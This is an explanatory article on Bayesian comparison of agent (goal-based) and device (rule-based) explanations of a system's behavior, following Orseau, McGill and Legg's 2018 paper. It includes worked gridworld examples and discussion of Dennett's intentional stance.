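# Bayesian model comparison between agent and device explanations of behavior

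## Two ways to explain behavior, and the tools for comparing them

Bayesian model comparison between agent and device explanations is a method for judging whether a system's recorded behavior is better explained by a goal (the agent explanation) or a rule (the device explanation). Suppose a yellow triangle moves through a maze containing four colored balloons. An observer may say "it turns when it meets a wall" and predict the next move from the cell in front of the triangle. Or the observer may say "it wants the blue balloon" and predict the next move from the shortest path to that balloon. For a while, both explanations may predict the motion equally well. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) showed how to compare them by calculating a probability.

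The triangle is the *system*. At each time step it receives an input (what lies in front of it) and returns an output (a move). The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of inputs and outputs, and the *observer* is whoever assigns probabilities to explanations of the system's behavior. A *device* is a description of the system as a direct mapping from what has happened so far to the next output. An *agent* is a description of the system by the utility function it maximizes, or nearly maximizes, in its environment. The same triangle can therefore be described both as a device and as an agent.

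### Dennett's three stances

The distinction goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which is possible in principle but hopelessly laborious. From the *design stance*, the player would ignore the circuits and follow the program, assuming the machine runs as designed. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can instead take the *intentional stance*, working out the most rational move given the goal of winning, the rules and the information the machine has, and expecting the machine to make that move.

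The more convenient stances rely on more assumptions. A prediction from the design stance goes wrong when a part breaks, and a prediction from the intentional stance also goes wrong when the design is poor. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. We can predict that it will sound at the hour its owner set without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but we need physics to predict what it would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

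For Dennett, success in prediction entitles an observer to take one stance over another. In his 1971 paper, he calls the choice pragmatic because an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman can each take a different stance toward the same computer without contradicting one another. In his 1981 essay, he adds that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it predicts is an objective fact. In chess, the stance rarely singles out one move, but it provides a measurable gain by cutting a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

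Orseau and colleagues set aside the design stance and formalize the other two. In one of their informal examples, a falling stone might "want to reach the ground", but that doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics gives directly. For the policy network of the go program AlphaGo, the goal-based description is shorter. The network is entirely reactive and plays at a high level even without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

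### Every behavior maximizes something

Dennett used a lectern to illustrate an obvious problem with this. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replied that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored its beliefs and desires to fit.

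The same problem arises with utility functions, which score states or trajectories by how desirable they are. Any behavior maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behavior and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that only twitches, and notes that the observation was already old when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based an argument on it. An even simpler example is a utility function that is zero everywhere, under which, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, all behavior is equally optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formalizes the claim with a proposition that, in any environment of a standard kind, every policy is optimal under some reward function.

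So a utility function that fits a system's behavior is no evidence that the system is an agent. An observer has to ask whether a goal describes the behavior better than a rule does, which requires a common scale for comparing the two descriptions.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

In a simplified version of the maze, the triangle reaches four walls one after another and can turn only left or right at each. It turns right, right, left, left, which is also the shortest route to the blue balloon. The observer considers one goal ("it heads for the blue balloon") and one rule ("it turns right at every wall"). Under each hypothesis, the triangle has a one-in-ten chance at each wall of turning the opposite way from the one predicted. For an agent, this probability is called the *error rate*.

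The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed outputs, given the inputs. All four turns fit the goal, but only the first two fit the rule.

| Hypothesis | Turns it prescribes | Likelihood of right, right, left, left | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: reach the blue balloon | right, right, left, left | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561 | 0.42 |
| Rule: turn right at every wall | right, right, right, right | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 | 4.82 |

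The last column gives the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood, so a lower value means a better prediction. The logarithm is easier to read because likelihoods are products and shrink quickly as a trajectory gets longer.

The data favor the goal hypothesis by a factor of 81, all of it from the last two turns, because the hypotheses agree on the first two. The lectern is an extreme case. "It stays where it is" and "it wants to stay where it is" both give probability 1 to everything the lectern does, so no amount of observation would give a reason to prefer either.

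Likelihoods alone do not give the probability that the goal is the right explanation. For that the observer needs a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before the trajectory comes in, and Bayes' rule, which turns priors into *posteriors*, the probabilities afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

An observer who starts with even odds ends with odds of 81 to 1 for the goal, a posterior probability of 81/82, or about 0.988. A more skeptical observer, who gives the goal a prior of 0.1, starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with odds of 9 to 1, a posterior of 0.9. The evidence multiplies both observers' odds by 81, and they still disagree because their priors were different.

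### Mixtures and the automatic Occam penalty

Few observers would have the blue balloon in mind in advance. With four balloons in the maze, a fairer starting point is a *hypothesis class* of four goals, each with a prior weight of 1/4. The *mixture* over the class is the average of its members' predictions, weighted by those priors. Suppose the shortest way to each of the other three balloons runs right at all four walls. The trajectory then has a likelihood of 0.0081 under each of those goals, and (0.6561 + 3 × 0.0081) / 4 = 0.1701 under the mixture. The odds for "some goal or other" against the single rule are 21 to 1, down from 81 to 1, because the observer did not know in advance which balloon was the goal.

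Bayes' rule also updates the weights within the class. After the four turns, the blue balloon has 0.6561 / 0.6804 of the weight, or about 96 percent, and the mixture's next prediction depends almost entirely on it. Orseau and colleagues give the general bound that a mixture's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of any one member by at most the logarithm of 1 over that member's prior weight. With four equally weighted goals, the excess is at most ln 4, about 1.39, however long the trajectory gets. In their method the observer builds one mixture of agents and one of devices, gives each a prior of one half, and compares the two.

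Suppose the observer also allows more rules. The four walls have different colors, and a rule may prescribe left or right separately for each color, which makes 16 rules. Whatever the triangle does, one of them fits with no slips and has a likelihood of 1. The other 15 give the trajectory a probability of zero, so the equally weighted mixture of all 16 gives it 1/16, or 0.0625. The mixture of four goals gives it a higher probability, 0.1701, even though the best goal fits worse than the best rule.

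The probabilities a mixture assigns to all possible trajectories add up to 1, so a flexible class, which spreads probability over many trajectories, can assign only a little to each. For example, there are 16 possible sequences of four turns, and a class that treats them as equally likely assigns each a probability of 1/16. This effect is the automatic Occam penalty, which follows from Bayes' rule without a separate term for complexity.

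It also removes the problem of trivial utility functions, at least in this small case. One of the 16 goals of the form "make exactly this sequence of turns" always fits perfectly, but their equally weighted mixture gives every trajectory probability 1/16. A utility function that is zero everywhere makes all actions tie for best. If the agent picks at random among tied actions, as Orseau and colleagues assume, each of the four turns has probability 1/2, and the trajectory again has probability 1/16. Both constructions can explain any trajectory because they rule none out, and they predict exactly as well as tossing a coin. The observer could get a better fit only by picking the goal after seeing the trajectory, but the weights in Bayes' rule must be set beforehand.

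The penalty depends on those weights, and spreading them evenly over 16 rules was a choice. If an observer instead put half of the prior within the rule class on the one rule that prescribes right, right, left, left, the likelihood for the rules would be 0.5, and the comparison would favor the rules.

### Inferring goals from actions

The table is based on an observer who already knows which turns lead to the blue balloon. In general, someone has to compute this. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each history, and the *environment* determines what the system observes after each action. In the maze, for example, a wall blocks a move and an open cell allows it. The *utility function* there is 1 for reaching one particular balloon and 0 otherwise. An *optimal action* is the first step of a best possible course of action from the system's current position. In the maze, this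 is the first step of a shortest route to that balloon, and several actions can be equally good.

Planning means finding actions that serve a given goal, while *inverse planning* means finding the goals that would make observed actions optimal or nearly so. Orseau and colleagues credit Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum with showing in 2009 that a program can infer people's intentions from their actions by treating them as rational planners in an environment. In machine learning, this kind of problem is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The aim is to recover the reward function from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high reward.

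Any such inference needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behavior. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), early algorithms such as Ng and Russell's (2000) assume an optimal policy, while many others do not. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes both assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who does not know how rational a system is cannot determine its goals from its behavior, even by favoring simple explanations.

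All of these methods assume that there is a goal to find. Suppose the triangle makes four turns, one of which agrees with the blue balloon and none of which agree with any of the other three balloons. The likelihoods are 0.0009 for blue and 0.0001 for each of the others. An observer who considers only these goals concludes with probability 0.75 that the triangle wants the blue balloon, even though all four goals explain the turns poorly. We can see this poor fit in the mixture's likelihood of 0.0003, which is about 200 times lower than if a coin toss decided each turn. Inverse reinforcement learning normally doesn't use this likelihood after ranking the goals, but the comparison between agents and devices depends on it.

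### What "relative" means

The 2018 paper came out of discussions at a 2016 workshop on "Mathematical and philosophical conceptions of agency", which Simon McGregor organized. Its subtitle is *A Relative Definition of Agency*, and it defines agency relative to an observer. Orseau and colleagues argue that whether to call a system an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. Their observer is an artificial reasoner rather than a model of a human, and its hypothesis classes and priors are explicit, so anyone can see where a given probability came from.

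Dennett was warier of this sort of relativity. In his 1971 paper, he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the reading that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. His test case, adapted from an objection by Robert Nozick, is a race of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Dennett held that they would still miss something real, because countless different finger movements all amount to ordering the same 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to the order whichever movements the broker makes.

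A Bayesian Martian would probably classify the broker as a device. If the outputs are finger movements, and the Martian's physics predicts each of them with near certainty, the device explanation would have a higher likelihood than any hypothesis about what the broker wants. If the only output is whether the order goes through, the two explanations might predict it equally well, and the Martian's classification would then depend on its prior.

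## What counts as a device

Orseau and colleagues define a device very permissively. It is any function that takes the history of a system's inputs and outputs and returns a probability distribution over the next output. With X for the set of possible inputs and Y for the set of possible outputs, both finite, a device is a function

d: (X × Y)* → ΔY

where (X × Y)* stands for all finite histories and ΔY for all probability distributions over outputs. "Turn right at every wall" is a device. So is "turn the opposite way from last time", because the history includes the system's own past outputs, and so is a function that gives each of four moves a probability of one quarter whatever has happened.

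The definition excludes very little. An agent's policy is a function of the same form as a device, so some device can reproduce any agent's behavior. But a device hypothesis specifies the function directly, whereas an agent hypothesis derives it from a goal by planning.

### The mixture of devices

A mixture of devices works like the mixture of goals in the maze. If w(d) is the prior weight of device d, the mixture's likelihood is

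M(outputs | inputs) = sum over all d of w(d) × d(outputs | inputs)

After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies each device's weight by the probability that device assigned to the observed output, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The mixture's next prediction is the weighted average of the devices' predictions, using the new weights.

Suppose the class contains only two devices, "turn right at every wall" and "turn the opposite way from last time", each with a weight of 0.5 and a one-in-ten chance of a slip. The triangle's last turn was to the right, and at the next wall it turns right again. The mixture gave this turn a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The first device's weight is now 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, so the mixture gives another right turn at the following wall a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the triangle turns right there too, the likelihood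 of the two turns together is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Averaging the two devices' likelihoods for the whole sequence gives the same result, (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. An observer can therefore compute a mixture's likelihood one prediction at a time.

Any model that assigns a likelihood to outputs can serve as the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues mention decision trees and neural networks, and they also consider the class of all computable devices, but they used a far smaller class in their experiments.

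### Twenty-four contexts

The triangle in the gridworld can move up, down, left or right. A device reacts only to the *context*, which is the kind of cell the triangle faces and the last action the triangle took. The cell can be a wall, empty, or a red, green, blue or magenta balloon. Six kinds of cell times four last actions make 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one of the four actions to each context, so there are 4 to the power of 24 possible tables, about 281 trillion.

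Orseau and colleagues give one of these tables as an example of a device that moves along walls. The columns for the four balloons are identical, so they appear as one column here.

| Last action | Facing a wall | Facing an empty cell | Facing a balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | left | up | up |
| down | right | down | down |
| left | down | left | left |
| right | up | right | right |

The triangle goes straight until it meets a wall, then turns left. A person would probably see that as one rule, but the gridworld's device mixture can't represent it as one. It treats each context separately, so it has to learn the four left turns as four unrelated facts. A table with 24 arbitrary entries has the same prior weight as the wall-following table.

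The tables also omit the triangle's position. Two walls in different places count as the same context if the triangle reaches both while moving up. If the route to the blue balloon turns left at one and right at the other, no deterministic table can produce all of it. This restriction comes from the chosen class of devices, since the general definition would let a device use the entire history and so track the triangle's position.

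### From counts to a likelihood

Because real trajectories contain slips, Orseau and colleagues give each context its own probability distribution over the four actions. A deterministic table entry is the special case in which one action has probability 1. The observer doesn't know these distributions and starts with a uniform prior over all of them, independently for each context.

Let T(c,i) be the number of times the triangle took action i in context c, and T(c) the total number of visits to that context. If the four actions had known probabilities there, the likelihood of the observed actions would be the product of those probabilities, each raised to the power of its count. Averaging this product over the uniform prior is an integral with a known solution:

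likelihood for context c = 3! × T(c,1)! × T(c,2)! × T(c,3)! × T(c,4)! / (T(c) + 3)!

We can get the same result without the integral. Under a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives an action that has occurred k times in n visits to a context a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 4) on the next visit, which is 1/4 for every action on the first visit. The likelihood of the actions taken in context c is the product of these predictions over all visits. The numerators for action i are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T(c,i), so their product is T(c,i)!. The denominators run from 4 to T(c) + 3, so their product is (T(c) + 3)! / 3!. Since only one context is active at any step, the likelihood of the whole trajectory is the product of the likelihoods for each context.

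If the triangle takes the same action on all n visits to a context, the term simplifies to

6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

| Visits, always with the same action | Likelihood under the device mixture | Likelihood under random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/35 | 1/256 |
| 10 | 1/286 | 1/1,048,576 |

On the first visit to a context, the mixture predicts no better than chance, but with each repetition it predicts the familiar action with more confidence. One exception among ten actions lowers the likelihood only to 1/2,860, a tenth of the value for ten identical actions. If the actions show no consistency, the mixture does worse than chance, because four visits with four different actions have a likelihood of 1/840, compared with 1/256 for random choice. A context that the triangle never enters contributes a factor of exactly 1, so unused entries in a large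 table don't lower the likelihood.

If the wall-following triangle circles an empty square room four cells wide, starting in a corner and facing a wall, each lap takes 12 moves. It visits each of the four wall contexts once and each of the four empty-cell contexts twice. After one lap the negative log-likelihood is 14.8, only a little better than the 16.6 for choosing moves at random. After ten laps it is 52.5, against 166.4 for random moves. The first lap adds so much because the mixture has to learn all eight contexts from nothing, while the tenth adds only 2.2.

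An observer could instead spread the prior evenly over the 281 trillion deterministic tables and allow no slips. One table in four agrees with the triangle in any given context, so the negative log-likelihood for the eight contexts would be 8 × ln 4, or 11.1, whether the triangle completed one lap or ten. However, a single departure from an earlier action in the same context would reduce the likelihood to zero. Allowing for errors raises the total from 11.1 to 52.5, even for a perfectly regular system.

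### A stone, a thermostat and a go network

Orseau and colleagues adapted their three informal examples from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), replacing Dennett's game-playing computer with the AlphaGo network. The stone is the easiest to write as a device. If its output is its position at each moment, the device repeats the last change in position and adds a fixed downward amount for gravity. The goal "reach the ground" predicts the stone's path less well, because every path that ends on the ground fulfills it and the probability is spread over all of them. Adding "as fast as possible" makes the prediction worse for a stone thrown sideways, because the shortest route would lead straight down.

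The thermostat was the borderline case, and in a simplified version the agent and device descriptions are exactly equivalent. The input is whether the room is colder or warmer than the setting, and the output is whether the heating is on or off. Only four deterministic rules are possible, and each matches a goal that prescribes the same outputs.

| If colder than the setting | If warmer than the setting | Goal with the same outputs |
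|---|---|---|
| on | off | keep the room near the setting |
| on | on | make the room as hot as possible |
| off | off | make the room as cold as possible |
| off | on | keep the room away from the setting |

If the observer weights the four rules equally and the four goals equally, and allows the same error rate for both, every possible trajectory has the same likelihood under both mixtures. The posterior therefore stays equal to the prior, however long the observer watches the thermostat.

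The tie depends on the thermostat doing very little. In his 1981 essay, Dennett pointed out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other parts. He then imagined adding an eye that recognizes shivering occupants, a way to buy boiler fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, and a routine for checking the weather stripping. Dennett wanted to show how a system's internal states come to be about something in particular, but his additions also matter for the comparison here, because each one gives the table new contexts to cover without lengthening the description of the goal, which is still to keep the room at the set temperature.

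The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a similar case for animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. These behaviors are unified by their goal, and Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything else they share with each other but not with the rest of what the animal does. By this standard, explaining a plain thermostat hardly requires a goal, because a single switch accounts for everything it does.

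The AlphaGo policy network is at the other extreme. It maps a board position to probabilities for the next move, so it literally fits the definition of a device. But an observer would struggle to predict its moves using a table with one context per position, because Go positions rarely recur after the opening and the table's prediction for a new position is no better than a guess. The agent explanation, that the network wants to win, applies even to positions nobody has seen before.

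The goal is short to state, but an observer still has to find the good moves. In 1971, Dennett gave this as one reason a prediction from the intentional stance can fail, since the observer may be worse than the computer at working out the best move. A beginner who is certain that the network wants to win may predict its moves hardly better than someone with no hypothesis. For that beginner, the agent explanation has a low likelihood even though it is short.

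### A kind of description

The go network is a reactive mechanism, but a goal describes its behavior best. "Device" therefore can't name a kind of mechanism, and a high posterior for the device class doesn't prove that a system works by reflex. For example, a program might search through thousands of routes before every move and pick the one that keeps closest to the wall. It would produce the same trajectory as the wall-following table and get the same score.

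*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates this distinction with an example from computer science. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in a nondeterministic automaton it may lead to any of several. Some tasks have a much shorter description as a nondeterministic automaton. For example, recognizing strings of zeros and ones whose tenth symbol from the end is a one takes 11 states in a nondeterministic automaton and 1,024 in a deterministic one. A deterministic machine that emulates the 11-state automaton is "behaviorally" nondeterministic, because that is the simpler description of what it does, but "mechanistically" deterministic, because of how it works inside. In the same sense, the go network is behaviorally an agent and mechanistically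 a lookup from positions to moves.

### The missing design stance

Orseau and colleagues meant devices to capture Dennett's physical stance, but devices arguably capture the design stance instead. The wall-following table contains no masses, forces or circuits, and its predictions are the same whether the triangle is a robot, a beetle or a drawing on a screen. In his 1971 paper, Dennett made this independence from physical constitution an essential feature of the design stance. He also described a case that closely resembles the device mixture. Sometimes a person is so unpredictable from the intentional stance that observers abandon it. If they have gathered enough evidence about the person's "response patterns", they can adopt what Dennett called a species of design stance. The device mixture gathers this kind of evidence by counting which action follows which context.

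But Dennett also tied the design stance to function, which the tables don't describe. One of his examples is the prediction that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, provided the machine is in working order. If the bell stays silent, the observer can say that something is broken. A device mixture has no category for "broken", so after enough failures to ring it would predict silence, and the earlier rings would remain only as a few counts in another column. Dennett denied that a diagram without information about functions is a design at all, and by that standard the wall-following table is not a design.

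*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) shows from Dennett's examples that the design stance is ambiguous. In a weaker version, the observer assumes only that a thing has parts with functions relative to some purpose. Someone who buys an old iron as a doorstop can assign it a function without caring what its maker intended. In a stronger version, the observer also assumes that a rational designer gave the parts those functions. Both versions ascribe purposes, so the tables fit neither. The tables are closer to a record of habits, which none of the three stances describes very well.

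None of this affects the likelihoods, which are calculated only from counts, but it does affect what a result means. When the agent mixture outperforms the device mixture in the gridworld, assuming a goal has predicted the moves better than tables with 24 contexts. This doesn't show that a goal predicts better than a physical simulation would, because the gridworld's device class contains no such simulation. The general definition of a device would allow one, and the stone's equation of motion is a simple case, so the informal examples and the experiments draw on very different parts of the device class.

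Whether the comparison also needs a separate class for designs depends partly on whether the design stance is independent of the physical and intentional stances. Vermaas and colleagues report the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that the design stance tends to reduce to the intentional stance if malfunction depends on what designers or users intended, and to the physical stance if it doesn't. Vermaas and colleagues disagree and keep both versions of the design stance, because engineers, psychologists and archaeologists use both to describe artifacts.

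A design hypothesis could make different predictions in the maze. Suppose an observer suspects that someone built the triangle to reach the blue balloon but could give it only a sensor for the cell in front. The observer should then expect a fixed table and give more prior weight to tables that lead to the blue balloon. The gridworld's device mixture gives every table equal weight, and its agent mixture predicts moves along a shortest route. Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two mixtures, "and nothing else", explains any trajectory, so they would classify this triangle as an agent or a device depending on which mixture predicted its moves less badly.

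## What counts as an agent

To score an agent hypothesis on the same trajectory as a device hypothesis, the observer has to turn a goal into a probability for each action. Orseau and colleagues define the steps from the goal to these probabilities.

### From a goal to a policy

Planning starts from an environment, a function μ that takes the history up to the latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next input. In the gridworld, μ is the map of walls, open cells and balloons. A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the trajectory at every step, such as 1 for reaching the chosen balloon.

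An action may pay off only many steps later, so the observer compares actions by their *value*. The value of taking action y after history h is

V(h, y) = E[ u(h, y, x) + γ × V((h, y, x), y′) ]

Here x is the next input, y′ is the system's next action, and E is the average over both. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count less.

Suppose the triangle stands in a narrow corridor, three cells to the left of its balloon, with γ = 0.9 and a run that ends at the balloon. If it keeps moving right, it gets the reward on the third move, so moving right has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. If it first moves up, it hits the wall and gets the reward one step later, so moving up has a value of 0.729. Moving left delays the reward by two steps and has a value of 0.6561. Moving right is therefore the only optimal action. In an open room with the balloon above and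 to the right, moving up and moving right would have equal value. Without discounting, all four moves in the corridor would have a value of 1, because the triangle could still reach the balloon after any of them.

A perfectly rational agent picks uniformly among the optimal actions. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues add the error rate ε. If m of the A available actions are optimal at some step, the policy is:

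- each optimal action has probability (1 − ε) / m
- each other action has probability ε / (A − m)

The formula needs at least one non-optimal action. If all A actions tie, the probabilities add up to only 1 − ε.

This differs slightly from the "epsilon-greedy" policy common in reinforcement learning, which picks at random from all the actions, including the optimal ones, with probability ε. With four actions, one of them optimal, and ε = 0.1, the standard policy takes the optimal action with probability 0.925, while the modified one takes it with probability 0.9. Orseau and colleagues made the change for mathematical convenience. In the standard version, if m of the A actions are optimal, the probability of each optimal action is a sum, (1 − ε)/m + ε/A, and the product of many such sums is unwieldy. In the modified version, each step contributes a single factor of 1 − ε or ε.

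### The likelihood of a trajectory

Suppose a trajectory has T steps, of which T⁺ are optimal for a given goal and T⁻ are not. If the observer knew the error rate, the likelihood would be

(product of 1/m over optimal steps) × (product of 1/(A − m) over the other steps) × (1 − ε)^T⁺ × ε^T⁻

The observer doesn't know it, and so averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1 with a flat prior. Only the last two factors depend on ε, and their average is a standard integral, the Beta function:

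∫ (1 − ε)^T⁺ ε^T⁻ dε = T⁺! × T⁻! / (T + 1)! = 1/(T + 1) × 1/(T choose T⁺)

The likelihood of the trajectory for one goal is then

(product of 1/m over optimal steps) × (product of 1/(A − m) over the other steps) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/(T choose T⁺)

The first two factors arise because the goal and the error rate determine only whether the next action is optimal, and all actions of the same kind are equally likely. The factor 1/(T + 1) is the probability of exactly T⁺ optimal steps, since a flat prior over ε makes every number from 0 to T equally likely. The binomial coefficient "T choose T⁺" is the number of ways to arrange T⁺ optimal steps among T steps, and each arrangement is equally likely.

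We can also calculate the likelihood one step at a time, as for devices. After n steps, k of them optimal, the observer assigns a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) to the next step being optimal. Before the first step, this probability is one half, so the observer does not assume that an agent pursues its goal well.

Treating the error rate as unknown, instead of fixing it at 0.1, makes a large difference on short trajectories. In the simplified maze from the introduction, all four turns fit the blue balloon, and two of the four fit each of the other three goals. With an unknown error rate, the likelihoods are 1/5 for blue and 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/30 for each of the others. The mixture over the four goals falls from 0.1701 to 0.075, only slightly above the 0.0625 for a coin toss, and the posterior weight of the blue balloon falls from 96 to 67 percent.

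The gridworld has four actions, so getting ten moves right is much stronger evidence. The table assumes exactly one action is optimal at each step.

| Optimal moves out of 10 | Likelihood | Compared with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/11 | 95,325 times higher |
| 9 | 1/330 | 3,178 times higher |
| 8 | 1/4,455 | 235 times higher |
| 5 | 1/673,596 | 1.6 times higher |
| 2 | 1/3,247,695 | 3.1 times lower |
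| 0 | 1/649,539 | 1.6 times higher |

Oddly, in the last row, a triangle that never makes a good move toward the blue balloon fits the hypothesis "it wants the blue balloon" better than a triangle moving at random does. This happens because the flat prior includes error rates up to 1, at which an agent avoids every optimal action. With one optimal action in four, random movement corresponds to an error rate of 0.75, so a quarter of the prior weight goes to "agents" that do worse than chance at reaching their own goal. The effect is stronger if two of the four actions are optimal at each step, when ten wrong moves in a row are 93 times as likely under the goal hypothesis as under random choice. An observer could avoid this by giving no weight to error rates above chance level, but would lose the simple formula.

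The agent mixture averages these likelihoods over the gridworld's four goals, with a weight of 1/4 each. For each goal, the observer finds the optimal actions from every cell of the maze and then only has to count.

A system that always takes the one optimal action has a negative log-likelihood of ln(T + 1) under its goal, which is 4.6 after 100 steps. The agent hypothesis fits only one parameter, the error rate, to the whole trajectory, whereas the device mixture is fitted separately in each context.

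### Agents that change their goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out that people often switch goals partway through a trajectory. The mixture above handles this badly because each of its members has a single goal throughout. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves toward the magenta balloon and then ten toward the green one. Suppose also that each goal has one optimal action at each step, and that no action is optimal for both. Each goal then fits half of the trajectory and has a negative log-likelihood of 26.2, compared with 27.7 for random moves, so the observer would take the triangle for a very clumsy agent.

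Orseau and colleagues solve this with a *switching prior*, which they took from work on data compression by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*. Instead of weighting individual goals, the observer weights whole sequences of goals, such as "magenta for ten steps, then green". Four goals and 20 steps give about 1.1 trillion sequences, but the observer doesn't have to list them. Veness and colleagues showed that it is enough to keep one weight per model and adjust it after every step. In Orseau and colleagues' slightly simplified version, the rule is

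new weight = t/(t + 1) × weight after Bayes' rule + 1/(t + 1) × initial weight

At each step t, the observer updates the weights as usual, then takes a fraction 1/(t + 1) of each weight and redistributes the total evenly among the goals, so no goal's weight falls to zero. After ten steps, a goal that fit none of the moves still has a weight of at least 1/44. With an error rate of 0.1, each further move that suits only this goal multiplies its odds against the previously leading goal by 27, so it takes the lead after two such moves.

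If a system keeps the same goal throughout, allowing for switches adds little to the negative log-likelihood. The probability of not switching is 1/2 after the first step, 2/3 after the second and 3/4 after the third, so the product up to time t is 1/(t + 1). This adds at most ln(t + 1) to the negative log-likelihood, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. A constant switching probability of 0.1 would add more than twice as much, and the penalty would grow in proportion to the length of the trajectory. The disadvantage of a declining probability is that later switches add a larger penalty. Switching to a particular goal adds ln 44, or 3.8, after 10 steps and ln 404, or 6.0, after 100.

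Switching doesn't combine well with the integral over the error rate ε. Orseau and colleagues don't explain why, but the likely reason is that the closed formula needs a single count of optimal steps for each goal. Once goals can change, a move may be optimal under one sequence of goals and a mistake under another, so every sequence needs its own count. If the error rate is fixed, the probability of the next action depends only on the current goal, and the update rule works. They therefore run the switching mixture separately for each of 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1 and average the results. This takes 50 times as much computation, and they warn that accuracy may start to decline after a few hundred steps.

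Orseau and colleagues used the switching prior, which allows the goal to change, for just one of their gridworld trajectories, in which the triangle gives up on the magenta balloon and heads for the green one. The negative log-likelihood drops from 26.2 for either goal alone to at most 10.9. Each change of goal lowers the prior probability and has to improve the predictions enough to make up for that, so the switching prior doesn't explain every aimless walk as a series of short-lived goals.

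### Trying to win and playing badly

An average chess player is trying to win but often misses the best move. The error rate in Orseau and colleagues' policy allows for such mistakes, but it treats every non-optimal move as equally likely. With 30 legal moves, one of them best, and an error rate of 0.5, every other move has a probability of about 1.7 percent. Overlooking a deep combination is then exactly as likely as giving away the queen for nothing. An observer who knows chess players would expect the first mistake far more often, and could predict the game much better while still assuming that the player wants to win. The policy therefore measures how close behavior is to optimal, which is different from whether it is goal-directed.

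A low likelihood for the agent class favors the device class. A weak player with predictable habits could therefore be classified as a device just because the agent hypothesis models mistakes poorly.

One improvement is to make worse mistakes rarer, as the Boltzmann-rational policy does. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the corridor example, with β = 20, the triangle moves right with probability 0.69, bumps into each wall with probability 0.14, and moves left with probability 0.03. An ε policy with the same overall error rate gives each of the three mistakes a probability of 0.10.

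But this still doesn't account for how hard the best action is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with a maze containing a blue and an orange star. The agent goes to the blue star when it is the only star available, and to the orange star when both are. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star instead. No reward function makes all three trajectories optimal, and Boltzmann noise can't explain the change either, because the values of the actions are the same. A limit on how far ahead the agent can look explains all three trajectories.

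Jacob and colleagues therefore replace the noise parameter with a search budget. The probability of an action becomes a sum over possible budgets, with each term weighted by the prior probability of that budget. Many search methods work in stages and could stop after any of them. A search to depth 20, for example, passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so the observer can score all 20 budgets with about as much computation as the largest requires alone.

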